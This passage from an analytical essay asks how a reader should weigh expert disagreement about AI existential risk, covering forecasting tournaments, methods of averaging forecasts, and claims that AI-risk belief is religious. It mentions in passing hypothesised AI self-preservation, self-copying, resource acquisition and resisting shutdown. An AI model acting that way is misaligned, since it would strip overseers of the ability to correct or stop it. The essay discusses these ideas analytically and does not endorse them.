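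*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann about when two perfectly rational people must assign the same probability to a claim. They must do so if they started from the same prior probabilities and each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows all this, and so on. If two people keep disagreeing about AI, at least one of these conditions has failed. Both may still be rational and have started from different assumptions about how the world works, so the theorem does not show that such disagreements are irrational, as it is sometimes taken to.

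### How modest to be

In his 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Gregory Lewis argued that on most questions a person should pay hardly any attention to the view she finds most persuasive, and should instead adopt an idealised consensus of the experts. She can still think for herself and share her conclusions so that others can take them into account. For example, she might conclude from the arguments that the risk from AI is 30 percent and tell people so, yet believe the risk is 5 percent, and bet accordingly, because that is where informed opinion lies.

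Yudkowsky argued against this kind of modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year. He claimed that experts sometimes get things badly wrong because of their incentives, and that an outsider can sometimes tell. His main example was the Bank of Japan. He had thought its monetary policy was far too tight, and by his account the economy improved once the bank changed course. The bank's officials knew much more economics than he did, but they stood to gain little personally from getting the policy right. He recommended that people test their own judgment often, for instance with bets, to learn how far to trust it.

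The example is weaker than it looks, because some economists were already criticising the bank. Yudkowsky was choosing between experts, which someone who defers to experts also has to do when they disagree. Having an explanation of why the experts are wrong is not enough either, because cranks have explanations too. Someone who rejects expert opinion needs a record of having been right when they did so before, and Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's early predictions gives some reason to doubt that Yudkowsky has such a record on new technologies.

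Lewis's advice has a different problem. It works well when there is a consensus to adopt, but on AI risk there isn't one. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 percent, while LeCun puts it below 1 percent. Modesty counts against both estimates, because anyone that sure of either outcome has to be nearly certain that a great many well-informed people are mistaken. But if someone's estimate is already somewhere in between, modesty doesn't clearly favor raising or lowering it.

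### Why the two sides stay apart

If one side didn't know the arguments, the reader could give it less weight. Field looked for signs of this in a survey of 111 people, mostly academic researchers, with some industry professionals and about ten safety researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other cluster saw AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

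Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21 percent knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. It is the idea that intelligent systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Another term, "scalable oversight", means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew this term, 15 percent thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

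Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. About 90 percent of those invited didn't reply, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Field also had respondents read either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and found no clear effect on their opinions, but five minutes of reading is a weak test.

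In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, months of debate barely changed the views of either the experts or the superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, even the most active participants changed little, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. Some participants blamed the format. They had debated in written comments with a dozen or so mostly anonymous people, and one said he often waited more than a week for a response, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. According to another commenter, about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Participants who thought the risk from AI was high also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, which suggests that some of the disagreement was about how fragile the world is in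 general.

The institute then tried again with fewer people and more contact between them. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of this "adversarial collaboration", a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Both groups read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

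Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that would keep the world's population below a million, or its economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

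By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. This is strong evidence against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the case for concern. The sceptics' resistance doesn't show that the case is bad, because the organisers had picked them for their low estimates, and people picked that way may be unusually hard to persuade. One of the two experts among them still thought it was informative that 80 hours of argument hadn't moved the sceptics even a few points.

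The Forecasting Research Institute found that the sceptics and the concerned agreed on more than a reader would expect from their headline forecasts. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned). The sceptics put the chance of a wider set of disasters, including the death of half the population, at 30 percent over the next thousand years, and the concerned put it at 40 percent. But the concerned expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones, and they put more trust in theoretical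 arguments with many steps.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds. The question most likely to narrow the gap was whether METR, or a group like it, would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and years without one would make the concerned less worried. Otherwise, the concerned gave most weight to progress in alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want, while the sceptics gave most weight to new lethal technologies and to AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways. Economic growth and most measures of AI capability mattered little to either group.

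On average, the METR question would close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Part of the reason is a limit on how far an expected event can move anyone:

P(catastrophe, if the warning sign appears) ≤ P(catastrophe) / P(warning sign)

Suppose a sceptic gives the catastrophe a 0.12 percent chance and the warning sign a 25 percent chance. If the sign appears, she can't consistently raise her estimate above 0.48 percent, because a higher figure would mean that her original estimate was too low. A sign could raise her estimate to 20 percent only if she had been almost sure it wouldn't appear, giving it a chance of 0.6 percent or less.

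### Averaging 20 percent and 0.12 percent

A reader who can't tell which group is right may want to give them equal weight, as Elga would recommend for peers. But there is more than one way to do so. The arithmetic mean of 20 percent and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent. The other common method is to convert both probabilities to odds, multiply them, and take the square root:

pooled odds = √(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017

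This is the geometric mean of the odds, which corresponds to a probability of 1.7 percent. Both methods treat the groups identically, but one answer is six times the other.

The arithmetic mean is right if the reader thinks that one of the groups has the correct picture of the world and that each is equally likely to be right. Her probability is then half of 20 percent plus half of 0.12 percent. The geometric mean makes more sense if she thinks both groups are interpreting the same evidence and each has misjudged its strength by some random factor. Such errors multiply the odds, so an estimate ten times too high and another ten times too low cancel out.

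The geometric mean of the odds also gives the same result whether the reader pools the two groups' forecasts before or after new evidence arrives. If both groups learn something that triples their odds, the geometric mean triples too. With the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, she gets 25 percent if she pools before the news and 22 percent if she pools afterwards. She can remove the discrepancy by giving more weight after the news to the concerned group, who had thought it more likely, but people who average forecasts seldom do this.

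Its drawback is that it depends heavily on exactly how small the smaller number is:

| Sceptics' estimate | Arithmetic mean with 20% | Geometric mean of odds with 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.01% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| 1 in a million | 10.0% | 0.05% |

If the sceptics say one in a million instead of 1 percent, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean falls by a factor of about a hundred. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero. People are bad at choosing between very small numbers, which is why the public's estimates of extinction risk changed drastically with the format of the question. So the geometric mean depends heavily on how small the lowest estimates are, which is what surveys measure worst.

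Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was about 1.6 percent, and he thought we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. He is right that an average can hide how likely it is that the risk is low. But a decision-maker doesn't know which world she lives in. If there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 50 percent, the probability of a catastrophe is 5.9 percent, even though the risk is most likely 1 percent.

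Eight weeks of debate lowered the arithmetic mean of the two groups' medians from 12.6 to 10.1 percent, and the geometric mean from 1.8 to 1.7 percent. The choice of mean made a much larger difference. Even after the debate, the odds were about 6.5 times higher with the arithmetic mean than with the geometric mean. In the earlier example of the researcher who called AGI "likely", each independent statement doubled the reader's odds, so it would take nearly three of them to raise her odds that much. Before and after the debate, a measure worth its cost only if the risk is above 5 percent would be justified using the arithmetic mean but not the geometric mean.

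For these two groups the arithmetic mean seems the better choice, because they appear to disagree about how the world works and not just about the strength of shared evidence. The equal weights are harder to defend. The institute recruited eleven people for each side so that they could argue, so the equal group sizes aren't evidence about which side is more likely to be right. If the reader gives the concerned group a 10 percent chance of being right instead of 50, the average falls to 2.1 percent. An 8 percent chance would lower it to 1.7 percent, the same as the geometric mean.

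## The claim that belief in coming superintelligence is a religion

Some critics would give the worried group almost no weight in such an average, because they think its members have taken up a religion. Others say the same of people who are eager for superintelligence to arrive.

The comparison started as a joke about the Singularity, the supposed moment when machines become smarter than people and begin improving themselves faster than anyone can follow. Science fiction writers called it "the Rapture of the Nerds", after the belief of some evangelical Christians that Christ will take the faithful up to heaven before the world ends. Cory Doctorow, one of those writers, co-wrote a 2012 novel with that title. In *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, an interview with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Doctorow wrote that he couldn't tell whether the Singularity was a technical or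 a spiritual belief system. Danaher makes a more sympathetic comparison in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, and distinguishes it from this kind of ridicule.

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought in popular books about AI and robots: alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and the belief that people will be transformed so they can live in it.

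Maciej Cegłowski, a software developer, attacked the belief as "Religion 2.0" in *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk published on Idle Words. He said believers imagine building a machine with all the attributes of God, feel they must act at once, and need money. Boing Boing was still recommending the talk in June 2026, in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?*

Recent critics have compared both warnings about AI and optimism about it to religion. Thelot (2026) argues in *The AI Apocalypse* that warnings about superintelligence resemble older prophecies so closely that policymakers should give them less weight. Vox, in *Silicon Valley's vision for AI*, traces AI developers' excitement to "recycled religious ideas". According to Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna say in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that optimists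 "deify AI" and that extinction scenarios make it seem "godlike". The two recommend ignoring both groups and looking at who holds power now.

Some of these critics claim that the movements resemble religions in their stories and social life, others that the movements' beliefs descend from religious ones, and others that people hold the beliefs on faith. The first two claims could be true even if people don't hold the beliefs on faith.

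### Stories and communities

The resemblance is clearest among the optimists. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) concentrates on Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Both expected people to escape their slow, mortal bodies by copying their minds into machines, and thought that machines could resurrect the dead by simulating them closely enough. They expected intelligence to then spread through the cosmos. Kurzweil himself called the work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion.

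The engineer Anthony Levandowski went further and founded an AI church. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* recounts that he closed it in February 2021 and gave its remaining money, more than $172,000, to a civil rights fund. In November 2023 he announced its revival and said that a "couple thousand people" were joining him. Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI, describes communities that openly deride religion and set out to perfect human rationality, yet return to religious stories and themes.

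Thelot finds six stages in most stories about the end of the world: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the rescuer is the researcher who works out how to make a superintelligence share human values.

Few people in the AI debate believe that whole story. Thelot combines the prophecy of optimists with the threat described by people who fear AI. Yudkowsky still thinks a superintelligence with human values is possible and desirable, but he doesn't expect a rescue unless companies stop building the machines.

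The template is also too broad. One of Thelot's examples of a rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. If astronomers saw a real asteroid heading for Earth, their warning would match most of the template even though it was correct.

### Religious ancestry

Geraci's best evidence that the beliefs descend from religious ones is a contrast with Japan. In the early days of industrial robotics, Shinto priests often performed rituals when Japanese factories installed robots. In Shinto, spiritual power can reside in made objects as well as in trees and rivers, and Geraci thinks this helps explain why the Japanese welcomed robots into daily life instead of hoping to escape into them. But the two cultures differ in many other ways, and the comparison is mostly about robots rather than superintelligence. Geraci says scholars have no idea how India's religious traditions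 might affect its robotics.

In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan finds older parallels. Late medieval theologians, he writes, imagined God as an agent of unlimited power whom no moral rule could bind. They distinguished what God could do from what he had chosen to do, much as researchers now distinguish a superintelligence that shares human values from one that doesn't. In the early twentieth century, the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected a planetary mind to push humanity aside and take its place.

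Philosophers have long disputed whether religious origins discredit an idea. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was illegitimate because it was a disguised version of the Christian hope for the end of history. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people came to believe in progress partly because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive. In his view, this belief filled a role that religion had left empty, and people then stretched it to answer questions it couldn't answer, such as what history is for. Moynihan suspects that something similar is happening to the idea of existential risk.

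But he also argues that forecasts of human extinction differ from religious prophecies of apocalypse. In those prophecies, God judges the wicked and rewards the good, so the moral order of the universe triumphs. If humans go extinct, the universe carries on without anyone in it who cares about right and wrong.

This weakens the case against people who fear AI, because Geraci's evidence was mostly about people who hoped to live forever. A forecast that a machine will kill everyone, good and bad alike, offers none of the consolations he found in Moravec and Kurzweil. The difference isn't complete, though. Moynihan, who drew this distinction in a 2020 book, now thinks he overstretched the idea at the end of that book, when he speculated about an ultimate triumph of mind over nature. He sees a religious residue in the hope that a well-designed AGI would give history a perfect final state.

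### The fideism argument

Fideism, as Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, define it, is the view that people ought to believe some momentous things without evidence, or even against it. The term came into philosophy from theology in the late nineteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord argue that people who expect the Singularity are fideists:

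1. The Singularity would be a momentous event, and nobody has seen it.
2. Belief in such an event must rest on rational argument, on direct perception, or on faith.
3. The arguments for the Singularity fail.
4. What people can perceive counts against it.
5. So people who believe in it do so on faith.

They published the full argument in 2012 with Paul Bello. The three concluded that believers would be fideists even if the Singularity happened, so they were judging the believers' reasons and not whether the Singularity would occur.

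The argument they most needed to refute came from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *The singularity* (2012), he argues that superintelligent systems will exist within centuries unless something specific prevents them. In Prinz's summary of the first steps, the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to emulate it. They will then be able to extend their method, for instance by running a simulated brain faster, to produce something more intelligent than a person.

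Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello answered that the first step isn't certain, because human minds might carry out computations that no ordinary computer can. Michael Anissimov, a supporter of the Singularity idea, replied that decades of cognitive science suggest otherwise, and that such claims usually come from an intuition that humans are special. Besides, the mere possibility of such computations shows only that Chalmers's conclusion is uncertain, and he already allows for exceptions.

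Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularised the Singularity, also replied. He agreed that nobody could prove it was coming, but thought proof was of little use outside mathematics. In his view, people who plan for new technologies have to imagine several futures and watch for signs of each. He even welcomed a little faith among entrepreneurs, since without it the world would lose some inventions. Vinge had his own forecast to defend, having predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, according to *The End Is A.I* in Popular Science.

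The evidence from perception has changed most since then. In 2011, the Bringsjords said that a sharp toddler could hold a conversation far better than any computer. That was fair at the time, but language models now converse far better than toddlers do. In 2012, they and Bello proposed as a milestone a machine that could write a program from a simple function given in standard mathematical notation. Language models now do this routinely. These successes should count somewhat in favour of the Singularity if the earlier failures counted against it.

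The weakest step is the list of three possible grounds for belief, because it has no clear place for evidence that makes something probable. Nobody has seen the sea level of 2100 or proved what it will be, yet scientists who forecast it aren't relying on faith. The Bringsjords do allow a moderate form of rationalism that requires only an "evident" argument instead of a proof. But then the dispute is about how good the argument has to be, and a person who accepts a poor one has made a mistake in reasoning rather than relied on faith.

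The charge of religion is also more plausible when the believer is nearly certain. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2050 a 40 percent chance is trying to match the belief to uncertain evidence. By contrast, Yudkowsky has put the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5 percent, and his co-author Nate Soares puts it above 95 percent, according to *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*.

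### From resemblance to falsehood

Thelot goes straight from similarity to setting the warnings aside. To reach the conclusion that they are false, a critic would need something like this:

1. Belief in coming superintelligence resembles belief in a religious apocalypse.
2. Beliefs in a religious apocalypse are false.
3. A belief that resembles false beliefs is probably false.
4. So superintelligence probably isn't coming.

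Kurzweil's beliefs do resemble a religion, but the resemblance is much looser for an AI researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent. The second premise, that resembling a religion counts against a belief, won't persuade religious readers. Cannon (2011), for example, holds in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* that the Singularity isn't a religion but is compatible with religious views, and for him a likeness to religion is hardly an objection. A critic can avoid this problem by narrowing the premise to dated predictions of the end of the world, since every such prediction whose date has passed has been wrong.

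The third premise fails unless the shared features are what made the earlier beliefs false. Hurricane warnings and vaccination campaigns also involve urgency, high stakes and appeals for money. People who predicted the apocalypse went wrong mainly because they took their dates from scripture or visions, which are not evidence of when the world will end. People who predict superintelligence mostly use test results and trends in computing. Those may turn out to be poor guides, but a critic has to examine them to show it.

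The genetic fallacy is rejecting an idea because of where it came from. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some scientists distrusted the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis, but its origins could not settle whether it was true. In 1965 astronomers detected radiation left over from the early universe, and most physicists then accepted that the universe had begun hot and dense.

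A more careful critic can make what philosophers call a debunking argument, which challenges a belief's value as evidence without claiming that the belief is false. If people would believe that superintelligence is coming whether or not it is, because they want to live forever or like stories about the end of the world, then their belief is no evidence that it is coming. In the same way, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is no evidence of a room's temperature, even if the room happens to be at 20 degrees.

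Recall the researcher whose "likely" (probability 0.6 if the claim is true, 0.3 if it is false) moved a reader from 10 to 18 percent. Now suppose that a share d of researchers would say it whatever the facts, while the rest behave as before:

likelihood ratio = (d + 0.6(1 − d)) / (d + 0.3(1 − d))

If half of the researchers would say "likely" whatever the facts, the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.2, and the reader's estimate rises only to 12 percent. If all of them would, it stays at 10. No value of d takes it below 10, so debunking can cancel the effect of the testimony but can't turn it into evidence against AGI. If she got her original 10 percent from the same people, she should reconsider that too. A researcher who declines to say "likely" still lowers her estimate to 6 percent, because those who would say it whatever the facts never decline.

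Believers' motives have no bearing on an argument that the reader can check for herself. Even if everyone who accepted Chalmers's argument longed for immortality, she could still ask whether the brain is a machine and whether people could extend the method they used to emulate it. Their motives do matter for the steps she has to take on trust. They should also make her wonder how many opposing arguments she hasn't heard, since people who want a conclusion search harder for reasons to believe it.

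Cegłowski would say that she shouldn't trust her own judgment of the arguments either. He imagines visitors in robes who argue that a UFO is coming. Their reasoning seems irrefutable, but they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so she should judge them from the outside, conclude that they belong to a cult, and ignore how persuasive they are.

This is good advice for someone who can't check the visitors' claims. But it returns her to the view she held before they arrived, which in the case of AI may not be that the risk is negligible. The advice also applies to arguments against the visitors' claims. Cegłowski borrows the idea from the blogger Scott Alexander, who noticed that cranks' histories convinced him and that the rebuttals then convinced him too. A listener who distrusts her own judgment that much should also distrust Cegłowski's argument that a superintelligence might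 fail to control people because even Einstein would struggle to get a cat into a carrier. Hinton and Bengio, who share the worry about AI, also don't look much like the visitors in robes.

### The same test for other beliefs

Climate science fits Thelot's stages about as well as AI does: a polluted world, warnings, floods and heatwaves, a threat to civilisation, a rescue by clean technology, and a sustainable society. Moynihan notes that opponents of the climate movement already call its scientists fanatics. But thermometers show that the planet is warming, so a belief can fit these stages and still have excellent evidence behind it.

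AI scepticism can also have religious origins. The idea that no machine could think like a person has obvious links to belief in a soul, and Cegłowski concedes that a very religious listener might reject the premise that a brain is ordinary matter. If religious origins discredited a belief, they would discredit this scepticism too. But LeCun doubts language models for reasons unrelated to souls, and many people worry about AI for reasons unrelated to the Book of Revelation. The article on Yudkowsky and Soares treats both the fear of extinction and the view that AI is a normal technology as worldviews, each so complete that the writer found it hard to take both seriously at once.

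The comparison fits much better for some accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. In one version of their view that Moynihan describes, physics and markets are driving intelligence toward perfection, and humanity should give way if it is an obstacle. He likens this to a medieval group, the Brethren of the Free Spirit, who thought that becoming godlike meant casting off moral rules. Believers assume that history has a destination and that people ought to help it get there, but no trend in computing shows either.

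When critics apply the comparison with religion evenly, it still fits claims that superintelligence is destined, promises of eternal life, and hopes for a perfect end to history. It applies more to Kurzweil and the accelerationists than to someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of disaster. The comparison also raises a fair concern about behaviour. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, told Vox that people will do terrible things for the sake of something sacred. That danger would exist even if superintelligence were certain to arrive.

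### Signs of faith

To show that people hold the belief on faith, critics would need to establish how believers treat contrary evidence and those who disagree. A failure to revise their views would be one sign. Many forecasters have changed their dates as AI progressed, but this is weak evidence of open-mindedness, since religious groups have often set a new date after the old one passed. Yudkowsky wanted to hasten superintelligence until he decided that it would be lethal, but he continued to believe that it was possible.

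It would be more telling if people said in advance what would change their minds. The concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate did this, although the warning signs they chose would have changed their views only slightly. Testers can now look for some of these signs directly, so Cegłowski's description of AI risk as "completely inaccessible to experiment" is out of date.

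Another sign would be refusing to apply ordinary standards of evidence to one's own belief. *The Pattern Stops Here?* (Axtell 2019), a study of such thinking in religion, opens with Wittgenstein's remark that in religious belief there is "No Induction. Terror." Yudkowsky, by contrast, told Horgan in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that people should use Bayes' theorem to reach well-calibrated beliefs. But his old predictions suggest that he has sometimes fallen well short of that standard.

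Wishful thinking would be another sign that the belief is religious. Cegłowski counts four routes to immortality in the ideas that surround superintelligence, so the motive exists. Armstrong and Sotala didn't find that forecasters tend to predict AI will arrive in time to save them from death, though hope may still have influenced the dates given by a few people in their mixed group.

The evidence on whether dissent is punished is only anecdotal. Garfinkel published his criticism of Yudkowsky among people who took AI risk seriously, and Ngo and Shah answered with arguments about deference, not demands for loyalty. Cegłowski claims that enthusiasts gain credibility by having outlandish ideas, which would discourage moderate views even if no one were punished, but he gives no data. One open debate can't show how many people kept quiet because they feared losing friends or grants. Researchers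 could learn more by interviewing people who left AI safety organisations after changing their minds and asking what they lost as a result.

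## AI-risk researchers compared with theologians

Most philosophers of religion believe in God, and most other philosophers do not. Few atheists change their minds when they learn this, even though philosophers of religion have studied the arguments for God the longest. A critic can therefore ask why anyone should defer to the people who have studied AI risk the longest. This comparison is about expertise, so it applies even to researchers who have no religious motives.

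The figures come from the PhilPapers surveys, two large polls of academic philosophers. In 2009, 931 philosophers took part, and 73 percent accepted or leaned toward atheism. In 2020 the organisers invited people from a much wider range of departments. This time 1,785 took part, and 67 percent favoured atheism. If we leave out everyone who gave some other answer, such as agnosticism, these are the shares who favoured theism:

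| | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in philosophy of religion | 79% | 78% |
| Other philosophers | 13% | 17% |

Only 47 specialists took part in the 2009 survey, but the gap was nearly the same in the 2020 survey. Specialists in other branches of philosophy differed much less from their colleagues in that survey.

Soon after the first survey, the blog What’s Wrong with the World (2009) offered one explanation, that specialists have studied the arguments for theism in depth and understand them best. Skeptic Ink's *80 of specialists believe in god* (2013) favours another, that believers are more likely to choose the subject. Applied to AI, the second explanation becomes an argument against deference:

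1. People tend to go into AI-risk research because they already think the risk is high.
2. So most of them would think so whether or not their research supported it.
3. So their agreement shows who entered the field, not what its members learned there.
4. So outsiders should not defer to them because they agree.

This kind of entry filter can be very strong. The 2009 figures imply that about 34 of the 136 theists specialised in philosophy of religion, compared with about 9 of the 678 atheists. If nobody changed their minds about God after choosing a specialism, theists were about 19 times as likely as atheists to choose philosophy of religion.

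### What philosophers of religion believed before

We can separate the two explanations only if we know what the specialists believed before they specialised. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz 2018) reports how 139 philosophers of religion answered open questions about their careers and beliefs. Respondents could give several reasons for entering the field. A religious upbringing, identity or experience was cited by 44 percent, interest in the philosophical questions by a third, and a wish to spread or defend their views by 7 percent. These are self-reports, and De Cruz thinks philosophers probably understate influences other than argument.

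She also asked how their beliefs had changed. Seventeen had gone from belief to non-belief, and 13 had gone the other way. Adriano Mannino, whom Skeptic Ink's *Philosophy 101 (philpapers induced) #8* quotes, had seen a similar pattern in her earlier results. He concluded that the field is full of theists because theists enter it, and that studying the arguments tends, if anything, to move people away from theism.

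The first half of his conclusion is well supported, but the second half isn't. Believers greatly outnumbered non-believers at the start, so more of them could change sides. De Cruz's counts for the people who are now theists, atheists or agnostics can be rearranged by where each person began, assuming that those who reported no switch had always been on the same side:

| | Now theist | Now atheist or agnostic | Share who switched |
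|---|---|---|---|
| Began as a believer | 74 | 12 | 14% |
| Began as an atheist or agnostic | 11 | 21 | 34% |

Non-believers were more than twice as likely to switch as believers were. This isn't evidence that studying the arguments favours theism either, because De Cruz's survey can't show how studying them changes people's beliefs. An atheist who found nothing in the arguments may have moved to another branch of philosophy, and then she would not have surveyed them. Someone who converted at 19 may have entered the field because of the conversion. The survey does show that most theists in the field were theists all along.

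De Cruz doesn't think that self-selection alone gives a philosopher reason to doubt their own views. A Christian who took up the subject because of his upbringing can still assess an argument well. An outsider who relies on a count of specialists is in a weaker position because she has only their agreement, and self-selection would have produced much of that whether or not they were right. Like the debunking arguments about religious motives, self-selection can only cancel the evidence that the specialists' agreement seemed to provide, and is no reason to think they are wrong.

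### Which arguments get made

No one seems to have published a similar survey asking AI-risk researchers what they believed before they entered the field. It would be cheap to run, and it should include people who considered the field and decided against it. Without one, the argument's first premise is plausible but untested.

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere describes a related filter that affects arguments as well as people. He says that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community has put the same effort into arguments against. He quotes a colleague from his forecasting group, Samotsvety, who compares this to Christian apologetics. Christianity has many more full-time defenders than full-time opponents, so a fair-minded reader who compares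 their arguments will often find the defenders' case stronger, whether or not God exists.

The colleague also explains why the imbalance persists. People who hear the case for AI risk and think it is nonsense usually move on to something else. A neuroscientist or engineer who leaves at that point may have only a rough objection, which the worried side can easily answer. Had they spent years developing it, it might have been much harder to answer.

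Sempere adds that some of the most committed people in the field say newcomers each have their own reason for rejecting the case, and that they can win each newcomer over by talking to them individually. But objections that fail individually can still be serious together. Imagine ten doubters with ten different objections, each with a 20 percent chance of being fatal to the case. Someone who debates the doubters one at a time will be right to think that each objection probably fails. If the objections are independent, however, the chance that at least one is fatal is:

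1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The same arithmetic can favour the worried side, which says AI could cause a disaster in many separate ways, so an objection to one does not rule out the others. Sempere doubts that there are so many ways. He thinks a disaster needs several things to go wrong in sequence, and he puts the chance of doom at about 10 percent. He therefore sees the imbalance as a reason to distrust estimates such as 80 percent, but not to ignore the risk.

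His colleague concedes that true views can have the same advantage. Defenders of evolution, who were right, built a large online collection of replies to creationists. The imbalance in the AI debate has probably shrunk, since critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor now argue the other side at length. A reader can partly correct for the imbalance by asking how many people have looked for arguments on each side, and by giving more weight to how well the best arguments withstand criticism than to how many arguments there are.

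### The filter on people who build AI

People who build AI have also chosen their field. Someone convinced that advanced AI would kill everyone is unlikely to take a job making it more capable, and so is someone who thinks it is useless. If most builders say that AI is safe and valuable, that also partly reflects who entered the field.

The filter is more complicated at the leading companies. Some people founded or joined them because they thought AI was dangerous and wanted careful people to build it first. These companies therefore tend to attract people who think that AI will be very powerful and that they can control it, so agreement among their staff on either point is weak evidence that it is true.

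An opinion deserves more weight when it goes against the views that the speaker's field tends to select for. If an AI-risk researcher says the danger is small, or an engineer says it is large, selection doesn't explain the opinion, so the statement's likelihood ratio is further from 1. The AI Impacts surveys are therefore more informative than a poll of AI-risk researchers would be. Their respondents had published ordinary machine-learning research, and that career probably attracts people who are comfortable with AI, yet about half of them put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10 percent or more.

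### When "you haven't read the literature" is fair

AI-risk researchers often tell critics to read more. Atheists call this response the "courtier's reply". The biologist P. Z. Myers coined the term when reviewers complained that Richard Dawkins had attacked religion without knowing much theology. Myers imagined a courtier who defends the naked emperor of the fairy tale by protesting that the emperor's critics have not read the learned works on his boots and feathered hat.

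The label fits a theologian who tells Dawkins to read about the Trinity, because books on the Trinity take for granted the existence of God, which he denies, but it doesn't fit one who points him to an argument that God exists. Even if Dawkins thinks that argument is bad, he has to know what it is before he can explain why.

The same distinction applies to AI. If a critic says that language models will never lead to AGI, telling her to read research on supervising a superintelligence is a courtier's reply, because that research matters only if she is wrong. But if she says that people could always turn a dangerous system off, she has missed the argument from instrumental convergence, that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to stay switched on. She needs to answer that argument, even if she ends up rejecting it.

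Both situations came up when a blogger who had stopped being an "AI doomer" replied to his readers in Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*. Several readers told him that any agent with goals will try to survive. He accepted this but called it irrelevant, because he had argued that language models would not become agents. More reading about what agents do would not have helped him there. He had also attacked the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, by arguing that intelligent beings can always explain their goals. A reader pointed out that a machine built to make paper clips could explain its goal and still be dangerous. The blogger admitted that his position had been "pretty confused".

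"You haven't read the literature" is a fair answer to a critic when the person giving it can name the argument the critic missed and briefly explain how it meets the objection. Simply pointing to a long reading list is unfair, because the side with more full-time writers can always add to the list, and a critic who had to finish it before objecting would never get to object.

### Converts

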